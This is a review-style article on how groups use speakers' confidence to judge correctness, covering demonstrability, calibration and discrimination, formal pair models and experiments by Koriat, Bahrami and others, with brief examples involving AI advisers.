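# The confidence heuristic in groups when correct answers cannot be demonstrated

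## What it means to demonstrate an answer, and how confidence differs from accuracy

The confidence heuristic is the habit of judging how right or knowledgeable a speaker is by how confidently the speaker talks. Juries, committees and friends choosing a restaurant can all use it, because group members usually know different things and cannot directly observe what the others know. Psychologists and economists study it in experiments on group discussion and on advice, including, in recent years, advice from AI systems. How much a group needs the heuristic depends on what other evidence its members have, and the best evidence would be a proof.

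A group of five people is asked what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Four members say 10 cents, and the fifth says 5 cents. She can ask the others to check both answers. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, which is too much. If the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10. Even if she mumbles this explanation, the other four can see that it is correct without having to trust her.

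Suppose five people estimate how many dried beans are in a sealed jar. Four guess around 900, and the fifth guesses 640, which happens to be right. She can explain that she counted the beans along one edge and multiplied, but the others have their own methods, and no one can open the jar to check. Nothing she can say distinguishes her from someone who is equally sincere but wrong. The group can only judge the people by how sure they sound, whether they have done this before, and how many of them agree.

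### What a demonstration requires

Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, gave the difference between these two groups its standard analysis. A correct answer is demonstrable when four conditions hold, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, restate in a review of the field:

1. The members agree on a system of concepts, verbal or mathematical, for reaching an answer.
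2. They have enough information to derive the answer within that system.
3. The members who are wrong can recognise the correct answer when someone presents it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to show the others.

People guessing the number of beans in a jar lack sufficient information. They all accept counting as the way to settle the question, and if someone opened the jar, the answer would be as provable as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem. A group arguing over a moral dilemma may have every relevant fact but no agreed system for reaching a verdict from them. The last condition, that a member with the right answer is able and willing to demonstrate it and has time to do so, can fail even in arithmetic. A member may keep quiet because she gains from the others' mistake, or the meeting may end before she finishes. Trouche, Sander and Mercier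 (2014) also point out, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, that someone who picked the right option by chance has no demonstration to offer.

Laughlin used the term intellective tasks for problems like the bat-and-ball problem, which have an answer that someone can show to be correct within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic. On a judgmental task, such as an estimate, a perceptual judgment or an opinion, no member can prove an answer during the discussion, and the group's job is to reach agreement.

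On intellective tasks with an obvious proof, the usual pattern is "truth wins", in which the group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it. On judgmental tasks, Levine and Smith report that the larger faction usually prevails. They call an intermediate pattern "truth-supported wins", which appears with vocabulary questions, analogies and general knowledge. In this pattern, the group adopts the correct answer only if at least two members support it, so one person who knows what a rare word means may well fail to persuade the others.

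Groups can gain a lot from truth wins. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011) describes a simple model of truth wins for questions with two possible answers. Each member either knows the answer or knows that she doesn't, in which case she guesses. If *k* is her chance of knowing, her chance of being right is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a person who is right 70% of the time knows the answer 40% of the time. If *n* such people work together, and whether one knows is independent of whether the others do, the chance that at least one knows is 1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ. When nobody knows, the group guesses. Two people who are each right 70% of the time should therefore be right 82% of the time together, and five should be right 96% of the time.

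That arithmetic assumes that nobody is ever confidently wrong. Every error in the model is a guess, and the guesser knows it. For this reason *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* does not extend the model to perceptual judgments, where people can misperceive a stimulus and believe what they saw. The bat-and-ball problem also breaks the assumption. Most people who answer 10 cents are not guessing, and Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who gave that answer were, on average, more than 80% confident. The correct answer can still win in a group, because someone who is sure of 10 cents can add $1.10 and 10 cents and see that the total is too high. This depends on the third of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, that mistaken people are able to recognise a correct answer. *The more the merrier?* (2018), a paper on group size, defines high demonstrability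 entirely by that ability.

### A matter of degree, and of who is in the room

Few tasks meet all four conditions, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a continuum. In one of their examples, a card game that Laughlin used, demonstrability changes as the group works. The experimenter has a secret rule, say "diamonds", and lays down a card that fits it, such as the four of diamonds. The members propose rules and play further cards to test them. Any member can show that a proposed rule contradicts the cards already on the table, but when several rules survive, no member can show which is right, and groups often choose the one with the most supporters. Further cards then eliminate wrong rules, so a member who has proposed the right one will very likely prevail in the end.

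*The Task Space* (2026) tried to quantify this continuum by turning Laughlin and Ellis's conditions into separate questions. One was whether others would recognise a correct answer "without contest" once someone explained it. A panel of 121 crowd workers answered these questions for 102 tasks from published experiments, and their averaged answers gave each task a score between 0 and 1. The researchers then had 1,231 people do 20 of the tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks but beat the best of an equal number of individuals on only five. Of all the task features, demonstrable correctness contributed most to predicting where groups would have the advantage. Unscrambling words ranked near the top and moral reasoning near the bottom. The study did not vary demonstrability while holding the rest of a task fixed, so other differences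 between anagrams and moral dilemmas may explain some of the effect.

A more important limit for using the concept is that the scores describe a type of task regardless of who performs it, whereas two of the four conditions are about people. A proof in number theory does not demonstrate the answer to a group that cannot follow it. Similarly, when one committee cannot settle a question, another committee with a calculator may easily prove the answer.

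A question can therefore have a known correct answer that nobody present can prove. Suppose five people without phones are asked for the capital of Australia. One says Canberra and the others say Sydney. She is right, but she cannot prove it without an atlas or some other source. Juries are often in the same position. One verdict may be correct in some absolute sense, as Levine and Smith observe, but the evidence in the jury room does not allow anyone to show it. This is easy to overlook when reading experiments, because the experimenter can score every response against an answer key that the participants cannot use during their discussion.

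Demonstrability also differs from difficulty. In *Demonstrability, difficulty and persuasion*, Hoffmann, Chesney and colleagues (2020) treat a question as more difficult when a randomly chosen person is less likely to find the right answer. An anagram that takes an hour to solve can be checked in a second. Their experiment varied demonstrability and difficulty separately. An adviser answered a question about two images, then tried by instant message to persuade a client to stake money on the answer. The high-demonstrability question was which image contained more black pixels, the middle one was which photograph showed a landmark in a named country, and the low one was which of two people the users of a rating website had found more attractive. Persuasion rose with demonstrability and fell with difficulty. However, the client never saw the images, and the conversation lasted 90 seconds. Counting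 pixels would settle the first question in principle, but the client couldn't watch the adviser do it. The ranking of the three questions therefore reflects what people think can be proved about a type of question at least as much as any proof they received.

### From knowledge to confidence to persuasion

When an answer cannot be proved, a speaker's manner may still carry information. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate this with two friends, Ava and Ben, who must choose between two restaurants. Ben knows nothing about either, but Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one. Ava will probably state her preference more firmly than Ben states his, and even if she never mentions her sister, Ben can reasonably take her firmness as a sign that she knows something. In this heuristic, which Thomas and McFadyen first set out in a mathematical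 model, knowledge makes people more confident and their confidence persuades others.

The example depends on the friends wanting the same thing. A used-car dealer may also know more than his customer and be just as confident about how the car will run over the next five years, but the customer has good reason to discount his confidence.

Ava's felt confidence is how sure she is. Her expressed confidence is how sure she sounds, or the number she writes down when an experimenter asks for one. Ben can observe only her expressed confidence. A shy expert can feel certain but sound doubtful, and a salesman can do the reverse. The heuristic can therefore mislead Ben either because Ava sincerely misjudges how much she knows or because her manner doesn't match her feeling. These two problems would need quite different remedies.

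Some evidence suggests that people reveal how confident they feel even when they would profit from hiding it. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, advisers took a share of the client's winnings but bore none of the losses, so they gained by sounding sure whatever they believed. Advisers who lacked confidence still failed to hide that they had found the problem hard, even though they communicated only by typed messages.

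Pulford and colleagues expect the confidence heuristic to have the most influence on judgmental tasks, where arguments are hard to formulate. This is reasonable, but it does not follow from the definitions. When group members cannot prove an answer, they can still use cues other than confidence, and the size of a faction is a strong one. Confidence can also sway a group that could find a proof but does not look for one.

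### Calibration and discrimination

Whether people should follow a confident speaker depends on how the speaker's confidence relates to accuracy, and the two can be related in more than one way.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that level of confidence. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about eighty of them. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014), a study of number sense and probability judgment, defines overconfidence in the usual way, as mean confidence minus the overall proportion correct. A person who averages 80% confidence and gets 65% right is overconfident by 15 points. Overconfidence is a cruder measure than calibration because a badly calibrated person can still score zero, if too much confidence on some questions cancels out too little on others.

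Discrimination is how well confidence separates a source's correct answers from its wrong ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes a common measure, which pairs every correct answer with every wrong one and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

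A source that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never shows which answers are wrong, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The table compares this source with two other imaginary sources that have the same accuracy on two-choice questions. One, like a member in the truth-wins model, knows forty answers in a hundred and guesses at the other sixty. The other overstates its confidence.

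| How the source states its confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "70%" on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| "100%" on 40 known answers, "50%" on 60 guesses | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.150 |
| "100%" on every right answer, "90%" on every wrong one | 27 points | 0.243 | 1.00 | 0.243 |

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. As *How to measure metacognition* (2014) explains, it breaks into parts:

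Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance depends only on how often the source is right, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each stated confidence level and the share correct at that level. Resolution measures discrimination and grows as the share correct differs more between confidence levels. The source that always says "70%" has no calibration error and no resolution, so only the outcome variance of 0.21 remains. The second source has a resolution of 0.06 because it can tell when it is guessing.

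The braggart has the worst Brier score but the best discrimination. A listener who had dealt with it for a while could learn that "90%" means "wrong" and catch every mistake, but someone who met it once would hear only a very confident answer. Discrimination helps a listener who can compare a source's statements with one another, which a group hearing one opinion from a stranger cannot do.

A forecaster can also easily be well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) examines forecasters who ignore the details of each case and always predict the overall average. On every calibration measure known before that paper, they score at least as well as forecasters who report the true probability of each event, and often better.

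Someone who has records of a source's past answers can fix its calibration by relabelling, so that the braggart's "90%" becomes "0%". Relabelling cannot improve the discrimination of the source that always says "70%", because there is only one label to change. People can also become better calibrated without getting much better at telling cases apart. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer, practised with an AI classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and then worked without it. Those who had seen the classifier's cautious original probabilities cut their calibration error by about a third. Their discrimination did not improve reliably more than that of participants who had seen other displays, and much of the improvement in calibration seems to come from toning down all their judgments.

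*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI model close to the 70% example. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly. The researchers adjusted its stated confidence to fit its record on a separate set of questions, then used the adjusted figures to decide which questions to hand to people. Accuracy rose to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so handing over exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The actual gain was much smaller because the confidence figures were similar for the model's right and wrong answers.

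## When following the most confident person should work: models and tests on virtual pairs

Discrimination, as defined in the previous section, compares one source's answers with one another, but members of a group must compare different people's answers to the same question. When two people disagree, following the more confident one helps only if the person who is right is usually the more confident. In 1995, Thomas and McFadyen gave the first formal account of when this should happen, and Pulford and colleagues set out that account's assumptions in detail.

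### Common interests and unequal knowledge

Thomas and McFadyen's model is a game for two players who want the same outcome but have different information about how to reach it. For the friends choosing a restaurant, the best outcome is that both go to the better one, the second best is that both go to the other one, and the worst is that they fail to agree and miss the meal. They can talk before choosing, but they cannot share their information directly. Thomas and McFadyen assume that speakers express confidence in proportion to how certain their information makes them, and that more confident statements persuade listeners more. They prove that players who behave this way reliably reach the outcome that is best for both.

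Suppose Ava's information makes it 90% likely that the first restaurant is better, while Ben has a vague impression that makes the second one 55% likely to be better. If they pooled everything they knew, Ben's impression would reduce Ava's odds from 9 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, so they would still pick the first restaurant, with an 88% chance of being right. Ben can reach the same choice just by noticing that Ava sounds surer. As long as their information is independent and neither option starts out as the favourite, two people who pool their evidence on two options will always choose the one with the stronger evidence behind it. Comparing confidence then leads to the same choice in much less time.

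In larger groups this no longer holds. *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making* (Marshall, Brown and Radford, 2017), an article on humans and other animals, gives the best way to combine independent votes when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each vote gets the weight ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the voter's chance of being right, and the group takes the side with the larger total. Someone who is 90% likely to be right has a weight of 2.20. She should prevail over two people who disagree with her and are each 70% likely to be right, because their weights add up to 1.69. If the other two are each 80% likely to be right, their weights add up to 2.77, and a group that sided with its most confident member would be right in only 36% of such disputes. A committee that always defers to its most confident member can therefore waste good information even when everyone's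 confidence is accurate.

The friends also have no reason to exaggerate their confidence. If Ben talked Ava into the worse restaurant, he would have to eat there too. Thomas and McFadyen described expressing confidence honestly as a social norm, while Pulford and colleagues think it may be automatic or even instinctive. Either way, the heuristic works only if most people are honest about how confident they are.

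The assumption that people express their confidence honestly fails when their interests diverge. A speaker who gains from a listener's mistake can sound sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one, and any adviser, human or AI, who is rewarded for sounding sure poses a similar problem. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, tested this with 55 pairs of students who judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. On each trial, one partner saw a target that made the answer obvious and the other saw one that left it unclear. If both wrote down the right answer, each earned 30 points, but if only one did, that person earned 60 and the other earned 0 or 10.

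The better-informed players suggested the right answer first on 63% of trials, let their partner make the first suggestion on 31%, and opened with the wrong answer on 6%. In pairs with common interests, the person with better evidence usually suggests an answer first, so waiting makes a person seem unsure. Players who opened with a lie and stuck to it earned 54 points on average, while those who opened with the truth earned 36. The less-informed players also mistakenly rejected about a fifth of the truthful opening suggestions, and usually earned the lowest payment as a result.

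Competition may also change how listeners interpret confidence. Singapore Management University describes a 2024 study by Laura Rees and colleagues in which confident speakers seemed more competent, and so were more persuasive, when competition was low. When competition was high, confidence could come across as dominance and backfire.

### How much the rule is worth to two people

Even honest speakers can misjudge what they know, so the value of following the more confident person depends on how well confidence picks out the right one. Suppose two people independently answer a question that has two options. Person 1 is right with probability *p*₁ and person 2 with probability *p*₂. If they give the same answer, their confidence makes no difference to the choice, and the chance that they are both right is *p*₁*p*₂. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. This happens with probability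 *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). Let *q* be the chance that, in a disagreement, the person who is right is the more confident. A pair that follows the more confident person then has an accuracy of

*p*₁*p*₂ + [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)]*q*

Two people who are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, will both be right on 36% of questions and will disagree on 48%. If they follow the more confident person when they disagree, and that person is right with probability *q*, their accuracy as a pair is 0.36 + 0.48*q*. This is above 0.6 whenever *q* is above 0.5, so any positive link between confidence and correctness helps them. If *q* is 1, they reach 84%, the same as under truth wins, where the pair is right whenever either member is.

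If one person is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the pair's accuracy is 0.48 + 0.44*q*, and they beat the better member only if *q* is above about 0.73. This threshold is higher because the pair could get 73% of their disagreements right by always following the better member.

| Accuracy of the two members | Both right | They disagree | Pair accuracy if *q* = 0.7 | *q* needed to beat the better member |
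|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 36% | 48% | 69.6% | 0.50 |
| 80% and 60% | 48% | 44% | 78.8% | 0.73 |
| 90% and 60% | 54% | 42% | 83.4% | 0.86 |

The last column is the right standard only for a pair who know which of them is better. Two people with accuracies of 80% and 60% who don't know who is better could toss a coin when they disagree, and they would be right 70% of the time overall. Following the more confident person does better than this whenever *q* is above 0.5. The rule is thus most useful to people who have no record of each other's past answers.

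Even when each person discriminates well, *q* can also be low because the two use the confidence scale differently. Suppose one person says "95%" when she is right and "90%" when she is wrong, while the other says "80%" when he is right and "60%" when he is wrong. Each has perfect discrimination, but she wins every disagreement because she always uses higher numbers. If she is right 60% of the time and he is right 80% of the time, *q* is only 0.27, and following the more confident person reduces the pair's accuracy to her 60%.

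The formula also assumes that the two people make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, so there are fewer cases in which relative confidence determines the pair's answer.

### A model of two people looking at the same thing

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, modelled where confidence comes from in a perceptual task and tested the model on pairs who could talk. Participants saw two displays of six striped patches, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately judged whether it was in the first or second display, and partners who disagreed talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, by how steeply their choices shifted from one display to the other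 as the contrast difference grew. A more sensitive person can detect smaller differences.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) explains the model with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed a line. Each umpire has an impression of how far the foot was from the line, with some random noise. His confidence is the distance he perceives divided by the amount of noise, and it is positive if he thinks the foot was over the line and negative if he thinks it was behind. The pair add their two figures and go with the sign of the total. When they disagree, the total takes the sign of the figure further from zero, so in this model a pair always follows the more confident person.

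The sensitivity of the pair follows in a few steps. After each person divides the impression by his or her own noise, both figures have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and their average sizes are proportional to *s*₁ and *s*₂. When the pair add the figures, the averages add up to *s*₁ + *s*₂. Independent noise grows more slowly, to a standard deviation of √2. The result is

pair sensitivity = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

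If person 1 is the more sensitive, the pair does better than person 1 alone only when *s*₂/*s*₁ is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Suppose the stronger person has a sensitivity of 1 and the weaker 0.8. The pair's sensitivity is then (1 + 0.8)/√2, or 1.27. At a contrast difference where the stronger person is right 84% of the time, the weaker would be right 79% of the time and the pair 90%. If the weaker person's sensitivity is only 0.25, the pair's is (1 + 0.25)/√2, or 0.88. At the same contrast difference, the weaker person would be right 60% of the time and the pair 81%, so the stronger person would do better alone.

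These figures fit the earlier formula. In the first pair, the person who is right is the more confident in 78% of disagreements, well above the 59% the pair needs to outperform its better member. In the second pair, the figure is 71%, but the pair needs 78%. Confidence still favours the right answer in the second pair, but not by enough for the better member to gain from listening to the weaker one.

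The weaker partner does harm because a single figure for confidence combines the size of an impression with how noisy it is. An umpire with poor eyesight who thinks the foot was far over the line can sound as sure as one with sharp eyesight who saw it slightly behind. If the umpires could report size and noise separately, they could give more weight to the one with sharper eyesight. Sorkin and colleagues had earlier proposed a model in which people do this, and the pair's sensitivity is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never below that of the better member. Under that model, the second pair would score 1.03 instead of 0.88.

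Marshall and colleagues describe following the more confident person as the best rule for two people, but their result assumes that each person's confidence matches his or her real chance of being right. A pair can lose by following the rule when this assumption fails. Suppose the people in the second pair turn their figures into probabilities without knowing how large the contrast differences in the test tend to be. The stronger person would be close to calibrated on these trials. The weaker would be about 75% confident on average but right only 60% of the time, because random noise often looks like a clear signal. If he learned that most of the differences were too small for him to see, he could lower his confidence and the pair would do better.

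In the first of four experiments by Bahrami and colleagues, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity made better decisions together than their better members made alone. In the second, the researchers secretly degraded the display for one person, both or neither, varying this at random from trial to trial. The 11 pairs beat their better members when both people saw displays of the same quality. When only one display was degraded, the pairs had no reliable advantage, and most of those whose weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger's sensitivity did worse than the stronger member alone. The model predicts that a pair's benefit rises linearly with the ratio of the two sensitivities, with a slope and an intercept of 0.71. The fitted line had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74.

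The other two experiments separated conversation from feedback. In one, partners in fourteen pairs saw each other's choices and learned the correct answer after every trial, but could not talk. These pairs did no better than their better members. In the other, eleven pairs could talk but never learned whether they had been right, and they beat their better members. No one in this task could prove an answer or look one up, so the last experiment is good evidence that people can use each other's confidence without an outside check.

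The samples were small, and the researchers secretly degraded the displays, so people could hardly notice when a partner was struggling on a particular trial. Colleagues who have worked together for years might discount a weaker member's confidence. The researchers also inferred what the pairs communicated from how well they performed, and they acknowledge that the pairs may have shared more than their confidence but used the extra information badly.

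### Virtual pairs

If confidence makes these pairs successful, a computer should be able to get the same benefit by combining answers from people who have never met. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had students do a very similar visual task alone and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He then grouped the students into 19 virtual pairs and took the more confident member's answer on every trial.

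Two steps in his method helped the rule. He matched the members of each pair on accuracy, which kept the *q* they needed close to 0.5. He also rescaled the confidence ratings to give everyone the same average and spread, which removed the advantage of people who habitually give high numbers. The rule still beat the better member on this task when he used the original ratings.

The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member, and they were more accurate than the better member's in 18 of the 19 pairs. When Koriat added a third person to each pair and took the most confident answer of the three, accuracy rose to 71.9%. These gains are modest. According to Koriat's supplement to the 2012 paper, the members of a pair disagreed on about 39% of trials, which implies that the more confident member was right in only about 56% of disagreements. When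 two people are equally accurate, that is still enough to make the more confident answers more accurate than either person alone.

In this study, and in another about which of two European countries had the larger area or population, Koriat chose questions that were representative of their subject. Most people got most of them right. He then reanalysed experiments designed to include many consensually wrong items, which are questions that most people answer incorrectly. In some of these experiments, participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Others tested general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

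| Questions | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual task, representative | 67.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Areas of countries, representative | 78.4 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| Populations of countries, representative | 79.7 | 82.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines and shapes, most people right | 82.5 | 85.9 | 79.2 |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.6 | 19.9 | 31.9 |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
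| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

On the lines and shapes that most people got wrong, following the more confident person was worse than always following either member, and following the less confident person worked best. When the two disagreed on these items, the more confident person was right only about a third of the time. The general-knowledge questions showed the same pattern, though the drop from 23.1% to 19.2% was small enough to be due to chance.

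Tossing a coin would have been better than following the less confident member on the misleading lines and shapes, because the less confident answers were still wrong about two-thirds of the time. A group that knew that most people got a question wrong could do better still by choosing the unpopular answer, but then it would already know the answer. Marshall and colleagues' formula likewise gives a negative weight to someone whose chance of being right is below a half, so the group should count that vote for the other side.

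The rule's overall usefulness depends on how common questions that most people get wrong are. For the lines and shapes, the rule scored 3.4 points higher than the better member when most people were right and 6.7 points lower when most were wrong. At those rates, it does better on average if fewer than about a third of the questions are ones most people get wrong. Among the representative questions about the areas of countries, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly on 78 questions and less confident on nine. For populations, the
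 figures were 72 and eight. In these two sets, then, the more confident people were wrong on roughly one question in ten. A group that deals mainly with trick questions or common misconceptions would face many more such questions.

### Why confidence follows the popular answer

Koriat explains these results with his self-consistency model. When people choose between two answers, they bring to mind a sample of cues, such as facts, associations or features of a picture. They choose the answer that most of the cues support, and their confidence depends on how consistently the cues support it. People with similar experience draw on much the same pool of cues, so an answer that most of the pool supports will be popular and confidently held, whether or not it is right.

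In his example, the more confident of two people is more likely to be right when they disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong when they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. Sydney is larger and more famous, so much of what comes to mind about Australian cities favours it.

The following invented figures illustrate the mechanism. Suppose 70% of the cues in the shared pool favour Sydney, and each person draws five at random and goes with the majority. About 84% of people will answer Sydney, with an average of 77% of their cues supporting that answer. The other 16% will correctly answer Canberra, with an average of 64% of their cues supporting it. If confidence matches the share of cues that support a person's answer, and a coin toss settles ties, the person who says Sydney will win about 74% of disagreements.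 A pair that follows confidence will be right 10% of the time, compared with 16% for one person alone. If 70% of the cues about Norway favour Oslo, the same process raises accuracy from 84% to 90%.

The model also explains why many earlier studies found that confidence was a good guide to accuracy. In those studies people were right more often than wrong, so the popular answer was usually correct, and researchers could not tell whether confidence was related to popularity or to accuracy. Koriat separated the two by including many questions that most people got wrong. Participants did not know how others had answered, so they were not conforming to a majority.

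He found a weaker version of the same pattern within individuals. Fifty people judged the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and he kept the answer each person had been more confident in. On questions that most people got right, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. On questions that most people got wrong, accuracy fell from 25.0% to 24.1%, which could easily be chance. The gain was smaller than for two people because individuals tended to repeat their answers.

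According to the self-consistency model, the size of a faction and the confidence of its members both reflect the same pool of cues. Members of a group that cannot prove an answer may mistake them for separate pieces of evidence. If four people say Australia's capital is Sydney and one says Canberra, the four will tend to be more confident than the one, but their confidence adds less support than it seems to.

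However, the model describes what happens on average. Someone who has toured the parliament in Canberra does not need to weigh up associations with Australian cities, and she may be the surest person in the room. Thomas and McFadyen had this kind of private knowledge in mind, and Koriat's data are compatible with some people having it. On the general-knowledge questions that most people got right, those who answered correctly were 14 points more confident than those who answered incorrectly. On the questions that most people got wrong, those who answered correctly were only 5 points less confident. For three of the 24 misleading lines and shapes, the people who were right were more confident, as they usually are on other items.

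### Pairs who meet and talk

When a computer picks the more confident answer, the partners never talk, so they can't notice together that a question is misleading or talk each other out of a mistake. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (Koriat, 2015) tested whether conversation might help in these ways. Partners answered separately, then took as long as they liked to agree on a joint answer. Forty pairs judged which of two irregular lines was longer. Another 40 judged geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false although most people believe it. Participants had neither a wheel for measuring curved lines, which would have settled the first task, nor a map, which would have settled the second.

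Discussion made the pairs more accurate on questions that most people got right and less accurate on those that most people got wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. For the lines, individuals were right 57.7% of the time and pairs 57.2%. For geography, individuals were right 64.4% of the time and pairs 66.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Discussion also made people more confident in both kinds of answer. When pairs settled on a wrong answer about the misleading lines, their average confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% after. Confidence rose even when the partners had disagreed at first. An outsider who judged these pairs by their confidence would therefore have trusted some of their mistakes more after they had talked.

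Virtual pairs followed the more confident member every time, by design, but real pairs did not. When partners disagreed about the lines, the pair adopted the more confident person's answer 58% of the time, and for geography 65%. Rescaling the ratings to remove habitual differences in confidence changed these figures to 61% and 60%. Even so, talking helped on the ordinary questions and hurt on the misleading ones, in both cases by more than the confidence rule alone would have. Koriat suggests that the exchange of arguments may be responsible. People who share misleading cues also have misleading arguments to offer. One participant, for example, argued from the number of segments in a line, which does not necessarily indicate its length.

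Koriat accepts Trouche and colleagues' argument that arguments can beat confidence on problems where someone can prove the answer. Two other findings are harder to fit with his account. He reports that Bang and colleagues (2014) found that real pairs did better on a visual task than the rule of following the more confident member, and that Hautz and colleagues (2015) found the same for medical diagnosis. He replies that neither study separated ordinary questions from misleading ones. This is a fair point about what the studies can show, but it also means that conversation can help when most of the questions are ordinary.

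How much talking adds may depend on how confident the pair's members usually are. *How Trait Confidence and Communication Shape Dyadic Decision Outcomes and Confidence Matching* describes an experiment in which 105 pairs answered general-knowledge questions. Some had no contact, some saw only each other's answers and confidence ratings, and some talked. A University of Sydney thesis, *Metacognitive Confidence and Communication in Dyadic Decision-Making*, reports that in this experiment, pairs whose members were both habitually unsure gained as much from seeing the ratings as from talking, while pairs with at least one habitually confident member gained most from talking. Ratings alone, which are all a virtual pair has, may therefore be enough for some people but not for others.

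The confidence levels of partners who work together also tend to converge. This has much the same effect as Koriat's rescaling. It helps when one partner merely tends to sound sure, but when one partner knows more, it hides a difference the pair could have used.

Outside the laboratory, no one matches people on accuracy or rescales their confidence. Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017), in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, studied an online game in which players tried to work out where in the world street-level photographs were taken. Each player first guessed alone and said how precise the guess was, from "could be anywhere" to the right region of a country. The team then chatted and agreed on a single location. In about 12,600 team games, more than half of the players misjudged their own precision. The more confident players had more influence over the team's answer even when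 they were no more accurate than their teammates, and they also proposed more ideas.

Some teams had a low *q* by accident, because their most accurate member was less confident than their least accurate one. These teams generally did worse than teams with the same mix of accuracy whose members judged themselves correctly. The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Results from an earlier version of the game, in which players rated their certainty from 0% to 100%, suggest one way this mismatch can arise. More certain players tended to be closer to the true location if they had picked the right region, but certainty was unrelated to distance among players who had picked the wrong continent.

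## Discussion experiments that set confidence against correctness

Participants in Koriat's experiments could not prove their answers to a partner, and Pulford and colleagues expected confidence to have the most influence in these conditions. But when Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) directly compared questions with provable and unprovable answers in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, a member's confidence predicted their influence better when answers were provable.

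Wesson's (2005) doctoral thesis, *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, reports how often a group's answer matched the one its most confident member had given alone. Participants answered multiple-choice questions of six types, ranging from mathematics problems through verbal analogies to matters of opinion. They first answered alone and rated their confidence in each answer numerically, then answered again in pairs or groups of five.

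| | Pairs | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics | 88% | 70% |
| Analogies | 72% | 58% |
| Opinions | 67% | 50% |
| All six types of question | 72% | 57% |
| When the most confident member was right | 89% | 85% |
| When the most confident member was wrong | 62% | 40% |

The lower figures for groups of five do not necessarily mean that confidence matters less in larger groups. If disagreements were settled at random, each person would get their way half the time in a pair, but only a fifth of the time in a group of five who all disagreed.

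The results for easy mathematics problems are the most striking, because almost anyone can check a simple sum. Trouche and colleagues report that the more confident member was right in 24 pairs, and all 24 adopted that answer. In another 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of them adopted the wrong answer, apparently without checking it.

However, there were only 12 pairs, and seven out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 85%. In some of the seven pairs, both partners may have been wrong, leaving no correct answer to adopt. Some of the 24 successful pairs may have agreed from the start, so neither partner had to persuade the other.

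### Why confidence predicted influence better on provable questions

One possible reason is that confidence is a better sign of correctness in mathematics than in matters of taste or prediction. Someone who has checked her sum has good reason to feel sure, and her partner may know from experience that people who sound sure about sums are usually right. The more confident member was right in two-thirds of the easy-mathematics pairs. If this is why partners rely on confidence, they are using the heuristic where it works well.

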